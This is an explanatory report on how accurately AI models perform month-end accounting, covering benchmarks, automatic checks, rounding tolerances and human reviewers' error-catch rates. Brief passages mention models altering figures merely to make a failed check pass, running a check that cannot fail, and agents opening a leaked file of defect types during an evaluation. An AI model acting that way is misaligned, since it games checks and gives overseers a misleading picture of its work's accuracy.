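Stronger models with better tools still fail most hard month-end tasks. Benchek and colleagues work at Mercor, which builds AI evaluations, and at Ramp, which sells finance software. For their July 2026 benchmark, 42 accounting experts created 160 month-end tasks set in ten synthetic companies. The model has to reconcile accounts, post transactions, explain variances, or build schedules and accruals. It gets a short request like one a junior accountant would receive, and has to find the seven or eight files it needs among dozens. It can open spreadsheets, use accounting software and run code.

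The experts wrote roughly 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the answer states that certain fees total $23,500. Another language model graded the answers, and in a trial its grades matched those of human experts on 97.1% of the criteria. Each of the nine models attempted every task eight times.

| Model | Criteria met, on average | Tasks fully right in at least one of eight runs | Tasks fully right in all eight runs |
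|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

For 93 of the 160 tasks (58%), no model produced a full solution in any run. Independent accountants who worked through 20 of the tasks from scratch agreed with the reference solutions on 273 of 276 criteria, which indicates that the tasks have definite answers. Schedules and accruals, which feed directly into the accounts, were the hardest category for almost every model. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria there, compared with 59.4% in reconciliation.

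These scores are low partly by design. The experts wrote 599 tasks, but leading models did so well on them that the scores hardly separated one model from another. Benchek and colleagues therefore kept the companies whose 16 hardest tasks gave three leading models the most trouble. They published ten tasks from the easiest company that qualified as a sample, and Claude Fable 5 met 67.9% of the criteria on those. It would probably do better on an ordinary month's work. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since July, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

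Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. In 53, the model had the information it needed but reasoned badly about it. It failed to find information in ten, ignored or misunderstood part of the request in eight, and planned badly or failed to correct itself in three. None of the failures came from misusing a tool, and none fell into the classification's category for faulty calculation.

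Most of the reasoning errors were about accounting. Claude Fable 5 released a restricted $15,000 donation because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to use a fixed number of room-nights as a denominator but subtracted the rooms that were out of order. In seven runs, the model reached a correct conclusion and later dropped or contradicted it.

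A sample task at a law firm shows how these failures combine. The firm had paid outside attorneys $23,500 and recorded the cost as an expense, when it should have recorded an asset recoverable from the client. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the ledger of client costs with the general ledger. Both showed a balance of zero only because the $23,500 was missing from both, but the model reported that they agreed and that no adjustment was necessary. It had opened the attorneys' bills but not the addendum under which the client would pay them. It still met 11 of the 24 criteria because its other checks were correct.

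### Misread instructions and wrong accounts

Poeltl and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, consists of 101 spreadsheets to be built from scratch, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. They ran more than 20 agents, each pairing one of eight models with software for working on spreadsheets. The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks, but that standard also covers things like readable formulas and consistent formatting. On numerical accuracy alone, the best result was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% on the hardest. A spreadsheet counted as accurate only if the answers to all its questions were right.

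They then looked for the main cause of the error in every inaccurate spreadsheet.

| Cause | Share of inaccurate spreadsheets | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paid a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared gross profit including other operating income with a budget that excluded it |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
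| Faulty construction | 11% | Booked a payroll-tax payment as an inflow |
| No sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market about 50 times too large |

Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the inaccurate spreadsheets, while faulty construction and failed delivery caused 13%. Among the weaker agents, which used Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make far fewer mistakes in building a spreadsheet but no fewer in understanding what it should contain. If that holds for accounting departments, a better model will produce fewer broken formulas but about as many working formulas that calculate the wrong thing.

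An agent's own checks may not reveal its errors. In one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast each item as its average over the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those five values, which is true of any average.

Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026), in *Crypto Accounting Bench*, found a similar pattern in real ledgers. They asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to reproduce the journal entries that seven organisations had posted for 118 crypto-asset transactions. Each model had three attempts at every transaction. In the best attempts, 97.8% of the amounts matched, but the models chose the right main account only 56.3% of the time. Across all 4,248 attempts, the models got the amount wrong in 198 and the main account wrong in 1,997.

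The comparison makes the models look worse at choosing accounts than they are. The models were given the value of each transaction but had to choose the account from a list that typically contained more than 500. The answer key also records what each organisation did, which may not be the only acceptable treatment. Even so, recording the right amount in the wrong account can be a serious error. If the example company receives $300,000 from another company in its group and the model records it as income instead of a debt, this overstates profit by $300,000, three times the clearly trivial threshold.

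The wrong basis and the wrong measure are now the most common of the six kinds of failure in strong models. Dropped intermediate results are less common, but all three leaders on APEX-Accounting still produce them. Arithmetic slips have become rare when the model can run code, and unit errors are not among the main causes of failure in any of the tests of recent models. Wrong signs and missing rows still occur occasionally, mostly in weaker models. A company that uses a small model to save money, or lets a model write totals as text instead of calculating them with code, should still expect all six.

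### Different results from the same model

A model can get a task right in one run and wrong in the next, even with the same files. In tests by Benchek and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 fully solved about 2% of the tasks in all eight runs, about 18% in only some runs, and 80% in none. It was inconsistent on most of the tasks it could solve at all. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform next month, and a company should run the same test several times before relying on the result.

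Running a task twice and comparing the answers reveals intermittent errors, but not errors the model makes every time. A second model may not reveal those either. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from different companies, both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole business. Comparing the answers of the seven agents that reported the share capital balance would not have revealed their error either.

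Results also depend on the budget. When Benchek and colleagues allowed Claude Fable 5 $1 of computing per task, it met 11.8% of the criteria. With a $50 limit, it met 55.2% and spent about $32 per task on average. Muse Spark 1.1 is much cheaper to run and lost less than five points when the limit was $1. A company that cuts a model's budget after measuring its errors has to measure them again.

The software around the model seems to matter less for the numbers. Benchek and colleagues compared a simple set-up with one based on Ramp's own, and the average score changed by 1.2 points, although Grok 4.5 gained 7.5. Poeltl and colleagues found that products using the same model differed greatly in overall spreadsheet quality, but numerical accuracy was largely stable across the commercial products.

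### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate

To set a tolerance, a company needs its model's raw error rate, which is the share of figures that are wrong when they leave the model, and some idea of how large the errors are. Taking the rate from a benchmark would be a mistake. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria on APEX-Accounting, but that doesn't mean 43.6% of its figures will be wrong, because the tasks were unusually hard and the score counts criteria rather than figures.

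The share of criteria or tasks a model passes can differ from the share of figures it gets right. Some criteria ask for an amount, while others ask whether the answer identifies a problem. A task with many answers is also much harder to get fully right than any one of them. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each of 130 answers right, and its errors were unrelated, it would get all 130 right only 27% of the time. In practice, errors are related because one misreading can spoil dozens of answers, so readers can't calculate the share of wrong figures from the share of perfect tasks.

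Most benchmarks also ignore the size of an error. Tumpati and colleagues reject a balance sheet wrong by two cents just as they reject one wrong by $2m. Ravnik and colleagues accept any number within 5% of the right one. If a model overstated all 2,000 of the example company's figures by 4.9%, every figure would pass, but the total error on $150m would be about $7.35m, more than three times overall materiality.

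Khattab and colleagues showed a problem with their own scoring by replacing every amount in correct journal entries with 999.99, which left the entries balanced but meaningless. On 92 of the 118 transactions, these entries still scored 0.85 out of 1, because the amount counts for only a small part of the score. A separate test for serious errors rejected them, but a reader who looked only at the average score would think they were nearly right.

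A model's error rate on a company's own documents could be higher or lower than on a benchmark, because the documents and tasks differ. Tumpati and colleagues used clean text, without the bad scans and missing pages found in a real accounts department. But much of the work in a real close is simpler than the tasks researchers choose.

Most of these tests also cover a single period, so they miss errors that build up from one month to the next. An early exception was AccountingBench, which the company Penrose published in 2025. It had agents close the books of a real software company and compared their work with a human accountant's. Poeltl and colleagues set a ten-year spreadsheet task in which errors can also build up, because balances carry forward over 3,653 days. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol built those daily balances incorrectly, and its cash figure was wrong by about 47 million.

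A company can still use benchmarks to decide which mistakes to look for and which models to try first. To find the raw error rate, it has to run the model on its own documents, with the budget and software it will use, and compare each figure with the correct amount. It should record the size and direction of every difference. For the share capital question, it would record an overstatement of 907.2 million, which the benchmark counts only as one wrong answer out of 130.

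## Automatic checks and the errors they miss

Some of a model's errors break a rule of arithmetic or bookkeeping. A company can find these before anyone reads the figures by running deterministic checks, which are fixed programs that always give the same output for the same input. A check's catch rate is the share of wrong figures it detects, and a false alarm is a correct figure it flags as wrong. Most of these checks test whether figures agree with one another, so they miss errors that affect all the figures in the same way.

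### From column totals to tagged filings

The simplest check recalculates totals. If the example company's model outputs a subtotal of $4.28m under rows that add up to $4.82m, the check catches the swapped digits. It can't detect a wrong figure in a row, or a missing row, if the subtotal matches the sum of the rows listed.

Checking that the debits and credits in a journal entry match catches an entry with $12,000 on one side and $21,000 on the other, though most accounting software would refuse to post it anyway. The check misses entries with the same wrong amount on both sides, entries in the wrong account, duplicate entries, and missing entries.

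Comparing each subledger with the general ledger checks the figures against a second record. If the list of unpaid supplier bills adds up to $6.1m and the ledger account shows $6.3m, someone may have posted a $200,000 bill to one and not the other. This comparison can't find an item missing from both, like the $23,500 of attorneys' fees in the law firm task. A match is also weak evidence that the figures are right if the same model prepared both records.

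The three main statements have to agree too. Net income on the income statement must match net income on the cash flow statement, and closing cash on the cash flow statement must match cash on the balance sheet. Total assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Retained earnings, the profit a company has kept, should rise by net income less dividends and any share buybacks charged against them. These checks catch a number that is right in one statement and wrong in another, which can easily happen when a model retypes figures. They don't catch a misclassification. If the model records a loan as income, equity is too high and liabilities are too low by the same amount, so the balance sheet still balances.

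Opening balances should equal the previous period's closing balances unless the company has restated them. Comparing the two can reveal that someone rolled a schedule forward from an outdated draft. It doesn't reveal an error that was already in the previous closing balance, such as the bonus liability that grew by $500,000 too much every year.

More checks apply when a company files its statements. Public companies in the United States and Europe attach a machine-readable tag to each number, in a format called XBRL. The tags come with calculation rules, for example that gross profit equals revenue minus cost of sales, and validation software flags numbers that break them. XBRL US publishes quality rules for American filings. One recalculates the totals in the three main statements. Another flags negative values where none should appear, so it may catch a wrong sign that the model used consistently.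 The newest, *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026), took effect in June and recomputes percentages and per-share amounts from the numbers behind them.

XBRL International, the consortium that maintains the format, says the calculation rules don't work across periods, so they can't compare opening with closing balances. They also miss errors in any total whose components they don't list in full. They raise false alarms when a filing contains enough items to trigger a calculation but not enough to complete it.

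A single mistake can pass all of these checks. Suppose the model misplaces a decimal point and accrues $375,000 of interest on the example company's loan instead of $37,500. It debits interest expense, credits accrued interest by the same amount, and lists $375,000 in the supporting schedule. The entry balances, the totals add up, and the schedule agrees with the ledger. The three statements show the same wrong profit, the tagged filing is consistent, and next year's opening balance will match this year's closing balance. Profit is $337,500 too low, more than three times the clearly trivial threshold.

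Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, built test cases with this kind of error. They generated a full year of accounts and tax filings for synthetic Brazilian companies, planted defects, and recalculated nearly everything that depended on the defects to keep the books consistent. Thirty companies each had one structural defect, such as a duplicate posting, and one defect that took judgement to spot, such as a private expense or a sale recorded in the wrong period. The original rules caught 28 of the 30 structural defects and none of the 30 that took judgement.

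A program needs information from outside the entry to catch the interest error. It could recompute the accrual from the loan's principal, rate and day count, or compare it with last month's. Theodoro and Theodoro later wrote four rules for the defects that needed judgement. One compares the date on a document with the month in which the company recorded it. The four rules caught every defect of the types they targeted in a second set of 30 companies. But someone has to think of a mistake before writing a rule for it, so human reviewers have to look for the rest.

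A failed check should also go to a person before it goes back to the model. A model that is told only that its figures disagree may change them just to make them match, as happened with the ledger feedback in FinBalance.

### Why correct totals can be a unit out

Published statements usually round figures to thousands or millions, so correct figures can fail to add up. Three expenses of $1.4m each total $4.2m, but a statement in whole millions shows 1, 1 and 1 with a total of 4. XBRL's original calculation rules didn't properly allow for rounding and flagged many correct totals. XBRL International announced their replacement in February 2023 in *Calc 1.1 reaches Recommended Status*. Its *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* sets out the principle that a total passes if some set of unrounded values could have produced all the reported ones.

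The 2022 candidate text of XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* treats each rounded number as a range. A reported 5,000, to the nearest thousand, stands for anything from 4,500 to 5,500. The program adds the lower ends of the items' ranges, then the upper ends, to get a range for the sum. It accepts the reported total if the total's range overlaps the sum's. In the example, each expense of 1 stands for 0.5 to 1.5, so the sum lies between 1.5 and 4.5. The reported total of 4 stands for 3.5 to 4.5 and passes. A total of 6 stands for 5.5 to 6.5 and fails. A total of 5 stands for 4.5 to 5.5 and passes only because the two ranges meet at 4.5. XBRL International accepts this slight leniency because the program can't detect which way a company rounds an exact half.

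A company can work out its own tolerance in the same way. If a total has n items and all the numbers are rounded to the same unit, rounding can shift each item and the total by up to half a unit, so it can explain a difference of at most (n + 1)/2 units. The company can round this limit down, since the difference is always a whole number of units. Subtracted items count the same as added ones.

| Items in the total | Largest difference the rule accepts | Limit that covers at least 99% of cases |
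|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| 5 | 3 units | 2 units |
| 10 | 5 units | 2 units |
| 20 | 10 units | 3 units |

The last column is much lower because the middle column is calculated as if every item rounds in the same direction, and in practice rounding errors mostly cancel out. If the digits lost to rounding are evenly spread, a total of ten items will be off by one unit or less about 90% of the time. For such a total, a company that reports in thousands could accept differences of up to $2,000, have someone review differences of $3,000 to $5,000, and treat anything larger as an error.

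Some companies cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest unit. A truncated 5,000 stands for anything from 5,000 up to, but not including, 6,000. If all the items are positive, the reported total can exceed their sum by up to n − 1 units but cannot fall below it. The program therefore has to account for which method the company uses.

Ranges also help when the same figure appears with different precision in two places, such as a table and a model's written summary. Under XBRL International's *Handling Duplicate Facts in XBRL and Inline XBRL 1.0*, 2,500 rounded to the nearest hundred is consistent with 2,000 rounded to the nearest thousand, because both could come from a value between 2,450 and 2,500.

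The ledger needs no such tolerance because it records amounts to the cent. The company should first recalculate totals in the ledger and accept no difference, then apply the rounding rule to the published version.

### Why the tolerance should not be materiality

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how loosening the tolerance affects error detection. A finance department might prefer a looser tolerance because nobody cares about a difference of 1%. Panda took the financial statements of 43 large American companies and made 1,942 faulty versions, each with one number changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%. A rule-based checker then tested 15 accounting relationships at several tolerances.

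| Tolerance | Errors found |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.5% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

The checker raised no false alarms at any tolerance, so loosening the tolerance brought no benefit. This is partly because Panda prepared the clean statements so that the 15 relationships held exactly. Real statements need an allowance for rounding, but for a large company that allowance is far less than 1%.

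At the tightest tolerance, whether the checker found an error depended on whether one of its 15 relationships included the wrong number, and barely on the error's size. It found all 738 errors that broke a link between statements, but only 31% of the errors in sums and 14% of those in comparisons between years. When Panda extended the checker to 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every clean statement. Some of the added relationships were incomplete. For example, one treated capital expenditure as the whole of the cash flow from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments.

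Panda's data averaged only 37 line items per company for the current year. A company checking its own accounts has the whole ledger, so it can write complete rules and should catch more of these errors. But changing a single number in finished statements usually breaks a relationship between numbers, while an error carried through the books, like the $375,000 accrual, does not. The 52.8% therefore can't be used as the catch rate for a model's errors.

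The looser tolerances are far too large for the example company. Even 1% of its recorded total of $150m is $1.5m, which equals its entire performance materiality. The clearly trivial threshold of $100,000 is also too loose, because small differences can add up across many schedules, and each may be the net result of larger errors that offset one another.

A company can use materiality to judge an error once it knows the error's size. A failed check shows only that at least one figure is wrong, and the size of the mismatch is a poor guide to the size of the error. The check's tolerance should therefore allow only for rounding.

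### Language models as checkers

A model that knows some accounting might find errors that no rule covers. Panda tested this with 105 sets of statements, 43 error-free and 62 with one error each. Fourteen models received the same prompt, which listed relationships to check step by step. The table includes the rule-based checker's result on the same cases.

| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
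|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Rule-based checker | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. A checker that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every error, so the high catch rates of these runs mean very little.

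The models' arithmetic was mostly right, but the statements listed only some of each company's line items, and the models treated the resulting gaps as errors. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2bn, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0bn. The other $16.8bn was in current assets that the statement didn't list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real differences with harmless explanations like this one. The prompt encouraged the mistake because it included the question of whether cash, receivables and inventory equalled total current assets. A calculator would not have helped, because the differences were real.

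Claude Sonnet 4 got a perfect score partly because of how the errors were created. Changing a number by a percentage often left it with decimals, such as $534.66m in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model's answers sometimes mentioned the odd format. When Panda rounded the altered numbers as a real company would, the model found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms.

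Panda warns against reading the results as a ranking of models. All the main results come from one prompt, and models have not yet been compared using a version that tells them not to assume the list is complete. The sample is also small, so a model with no false alarms in 43 clean statements could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 8.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the one model that did well, flagged every clean statement, so a company that uses a model as a checker has to test it again after each upgrade.

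Models seem to do better when they have the records behind the statements. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), the paper behind the AuditBench benchmark, Wang, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the transactions along with the statements. Both models recognised all the correct statements and all those with a single error. But GPT-4 completed only 4.1% of the single-error audits, which also required it to locate and explain the error, cite the accounting standard and correct the table. GPT-4 had written the synthetic transactions, which may have made them unusually easy to follow.

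A language model is the wrong tool for detecting some errors. In *FINAUDITING*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on faults in real XBRL filings and found that accuracy dropped by up to 60–90% when a task involved several linked documents. An XBRL US rule already detects each of the common faults they list, such as negative values and totals that don't add up.

Models are more useful for checking the text around the numbers, where a report may claim growth of 10.9% while its table shows 5.7%. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents to create a benchmark called FinED-Bench. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for human reviewers. On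 errors that required reasoning, such as the conflicting growth rates, GPT-4o scored 38.0%.

Despite that low score, GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors, while the human reviewers found only 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were right, compared with 85% of the reviewers'. A flag counted only if it also named the right type of error. He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. They also left out balance sheets and income statements, because checking those often requires a company's historical data.

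### What misses and false alarms cost

A checker that finds more errors but raises more false alarms may be better or worse than a quieter one, depending on what each kind of mistake costs. Theodoro and Theodoro compare checkers by their total loss:

Loss = the sum of the costs of all missed defects + (cost of one false alarm × number of false alarms)

One estimate bases the cost of a missed defect on the penalty in Brazilian tax law. For defects that need judgement, the cost is the amount involved plus a 75% fine, multiplied by the chance that the tax authority audits the company. If that chance is 15%, missing a defect of R$40,000 (Brazilian reais) has an expected cost of 0.15 × 1.75 × 40,000, or R$10,500. A false alarm costs R$250 of professional time, so the miss costs as much as 42 false alarms.

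On the main set of 30 synthetic companies, the strongest rules had a lower average loss than every agent. With clean scans of the source documents, the average loss per company was R$108 for the rules and R$5,699 for the best agent. With badly degraded scans, the losses were R$4,937 and R$5,986, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A later test used degraded scans from 60 companies to evaluate ways of combining rules and models. The rules are normally applied to text that ordinary optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts from the pages.

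| Method | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| No checks | R$26,430 |
| Agent that reads the page images, with the original rules | R$7,458 |
| Strongest rules, with OCR text | R$4,514 |
| Strongest rules, plus the agent's findings | R$3,835 |
| Strongest rules, with text transcribed by a model | R$682 |

Adding the agent's findings to the rules lowered the average loss by R$679, but the combination cost more than the rules alone in 45 of the 60 companies and less in only nine. Overall, the agent caught nine more defects and raised 123 more false alarms. Catching those nine defects saved about R$71,500, so the agent was worth adding only if a false alarm cost less than R$581. At R$1,500 per false alarm, the other price that Theodoro and Theodoro tested, adding the agent increased the average loss by R$1,883.

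The same model was much more useful when it only transcribed the scanned pages. With its transcript, the rules found 121 of the 123 planted defects, as many as with a perfect one. This method cost less than the rules plus the agent in 54 companies and the same in the other six.

The rules had an advantage because they shared a list of keywords with the program that planted the defects. In another 30 companies, Theodoro and Theodoro changed the wording of most of the defects. The strongest rules then found 15 of 75 defects and the agent found 46, which made the agent R$7,514 cheaper per company. All of that saving came from delivery stamps in a date format that the rules couldn't read, and adding one date pattern to the rules would probably have removed it. Where the new wording changed more than a format, the rules found none of 45 defects and the agent found 20. A company that relies on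 rules has to update them when its suppliers change their documents.

Theodoro and Theodoro do not present any of these results as confirmatory. They call their first study exploratory because the agents could open a file that listed the types of defect, and did so in most of the runs they inspected. On the main set, they improved the agents and wrote the strongest rules after studying failures on the same companies. Their preregistered plan for the set of 60 required a separate program to confirm every planted defect. The program confirmed only 121 of 123, so by their own rule all results on that set are exploratory. The plan also did not include the comparison between transcription and the rules plus the agent. For the agents on that set, they used a single inexpensive model and told it in the prompt that a rejected finding carried no penalty, which may explain some of the false alarms.

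In the first study, the agents could run the rules whenever they liked, and the leaked file should have helped them. Even so, the better of the two main agents caught only 58% of the structural defects, while the rules alone caught 93%. A company should run its deterministic checks every time instead of letting the model decide when to run them.

The example company can use the same formula before it adds a model as a checker. Suppose 40 of its 2,000 figures are wrong and its rules catch 24 of them without a false alarm. A model would catch 12 of the remaining 16, but would also wrongly flag 392 (20%) of the 1,960 correct figures. If each false alarm takes $50 of staff time, they cost $19,600, so adding the model saves money only if the average missed error costs more than about $1,630.

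A missed error can cost a company more or less than the amount misstated. A $30,000 error found at the next close may take only an hour to correct. The missing $150,000 accrual that hid a breach of the loan terms could cost the company far more than $150,000.

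## Reviewer sign-off and how many errors reviewers catch

Companies rely on people to find the errors that automatic checks miss. An accountant reads the model's schedule, a controller approves it, and two executives later certify the accounts that include it. Their signatures show that a review took place, but not how many errors it caught. In experiments, people who checked spreadsheets and budgets found roughly 40% to 70% of the errors.

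### Who signs, and what the signature covers

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position and results in all material respects. They also take responsibility for the company's controls and state whether they concluded that those controls work.

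Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion. The PCAOB (2012) noted that under SEC rules, management cannot call internal control effective if it has even one material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through, whether or not one has occurred. If a company's only protection against a model's errors is a reviewer who can't detect them, the company could have a material weakness even in a year when the model made no errors.

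Neither section requires the executives to recalculate anything. The accountant who checks the model's schedule signs off on it under the company's own procedures, and the executives depend on that check.

Auditors have separate rules for signing off their own work.

| PCAOB standard | What it requires | International counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| AS 1201, supervision | The partner in charge supervises the audit team and reviews its work, more closely where the risk is higher | ISA 220 (Revised) |
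| AS 1215, documentation | An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can tell from the file what the team did and concluded, who did the work, who reviewed it and when | ISA 230 |
| AS 1220, engagement quality review | A qualified reviewer outside the team evaluates the main judgements and must approve before the firm issues its report | ISQM 2 |

These standards bind the audit firm and don't govern how the example company reviews its model's accruals, but the company could borrow the test in AS 1215. If a file contains only a reviewer's initials and a date, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewer recalculated the accrual or just glanced at it.

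### What an investigation threshold lets through

Much of the review in a month-end close consists of comparing recorded amounts with expected ones, such as last year's or the budget's, and investigating large differences. Auditors call this a management review control. AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on auditing internal control, requires them to judge whether such a control is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which uses the standard's old name, Auditing Standard No. 5, precision depends partly on the size of difference that prompts an investigation. The closer that threshold is to materiality, the greater the risk of missing a material misstatement.

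Suppose the example company's controller investigates differences of $250,000 or more, which is only an eighth of the company's overall materiality of $2.0m. In one month, the model understates seven supplier accruals by $240,000 each, and all seven pass without investigation. The errors total $1.68m, which is above performance materiality of $1.5m. Two more such errors would bring the total to $2.16m, above overall materiality.

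The total error that can pass in this way is at most the number of comparisons multiplied by the threshold. If the controller compares 30 amounts, the threshold would have to be $50,000 to keep that maximum at $1.5m, and investigating so many small differences might take days. It would be quicker to keep the $250,000 threshold and also add up the differences that nobody investigated. The seven errors would then appear as one unexplained difference of $1.68m.

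The calculation assumes that the expected amounts are right. If an expense fell by $200,000 but the model overstated it by $400,000, the controller would see an increase of only $200,000 and not investigate it. Comparing with last year also fails when last year's figure contains the same error. The faulty bonus formula, for example, would cause an unexpected increase in the first year and none after that. The PCAOB's staff therefore list the predictability of the expected amount as another factor in precision, and warn that comparisons with budgets may not be enough for complex or unpredictable accounts.

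A comparison can still catch errors that pass every arithmetic check, such as the misplaced decimal point in the interest accrual. The $337,500 difference would stand out if the controller compared the accrual with the amount expected from the loan contract. The controller would have to check that loan separately, because a fall in other interest could hide the error in a combined total. The PCAOB's staff say that more detailed comparisons are generally more precise.

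The alert also states that a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness." In its example, branch controllers compare expenses with forecasts and discuss large differences with the chief financial officer. The auditor repeats some of the comparisons, checks whether the controllers investigated the right differences, and reads summaries of the discussions. Auditors can't conclude that a control works just because they found no misstatements. In 46 of 309 audits (15%) that the PCAOB inspected in 2010, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. Protiviti's *PCAOB Issues Staff Update and Preview of 2019 Inspection Observations* shows that nine years later inspectors were still finding auditors who had not properly tested the precision of reviews.

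### How often people make errors themselves

A model's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone and made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets from companies and other organisations found errors in 94% of them.

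At an error rate of 3.9%, a person preparing the example company's 2,000 figures would make about 78 errors. The share of wrong figures would probably be higher, because most of this research counts an error only in the cell where someone made it, not in the cells that depend on it. A company comparing a person with a model has to count errors the same way for both.

Experience seems to help less than most people would expect. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a study that compared undergraduates with two groups of business students, one with little spreadsheet experience and one with at least 250 hours of it. The three groups' error rates were 2.2%, 2.1% and 1.1%, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the experienced group had only 17 members, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

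### How many errors reviewers catch

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko's review covers nine experiments in which a total of over 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets and found 60% of the errors on average.

In most such experiments, the researchers plant the errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, instead used 44 income statement forecasts in which students had made 97 errors, and gave each forecast to another student to check. They also describe a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson, who gave a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors to 65 people who averaged almost seven years of spreadsheet experience.

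In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked accounting and finance students and a group of professionals, eight of them accountants, to correct 42 errors planted in a workbook of payroll, office expenses and projections.

| Reviewers | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Nine experiments reviewed by Panko | 60% |
| Students checking real errors (Aurigemma and Panko) | 56% |
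| Experienced spreadsheet users (Anderson) | 37% |
| 13 professionals (Bishop and McDaid) | 72% |
| 34 students (Bishop and McDaid) | 58% |

In Aurigemma and Panko's experiment, reviewers found 69% of the slips people made when typing a number or formula, but only 48% of the errors in which the person had planned the wrong calculation. Strong models in 2026 typically make mistakes like the second kind, writing a formula that works but calculates the wrong thing. A company that assumes its reviewers catch 60% of such errors may therefore be too optimistic.

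The professionals did better than the students overall, but not on every error. One formula tested expenses against a limit of 7,000 when the instructions gave 70,000. 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't look at it closely. Some professionals also noticed errors but corrected them wrongly. For one wrong link between worksheets, 46% did this, while 38% made the right correction.

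### When a model prepared the work

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 813 human resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents regardless of the stated source.

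Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of the problems they flagged were real. Managers who thought a person had written the drafts caught almost exactly the same share of errors, so the low rate doesn't seem to come from trusting AI too much. The short time limit may explain part of it. Wiles and colleagues don't report separate results for the budgets.

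Calling the AI an employee had no effect on average. But at companies that already list AI agents on their organisation charts, it reduced the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points, from 37%. Managers there also assigned themselves 9 points less of the responsibility and the AI 8 points more. Only about a quarter of the managers worked at such companies, so these estimates are less certain than the overall result. In its summary of the article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm BCG reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the drop was limited to these companies.

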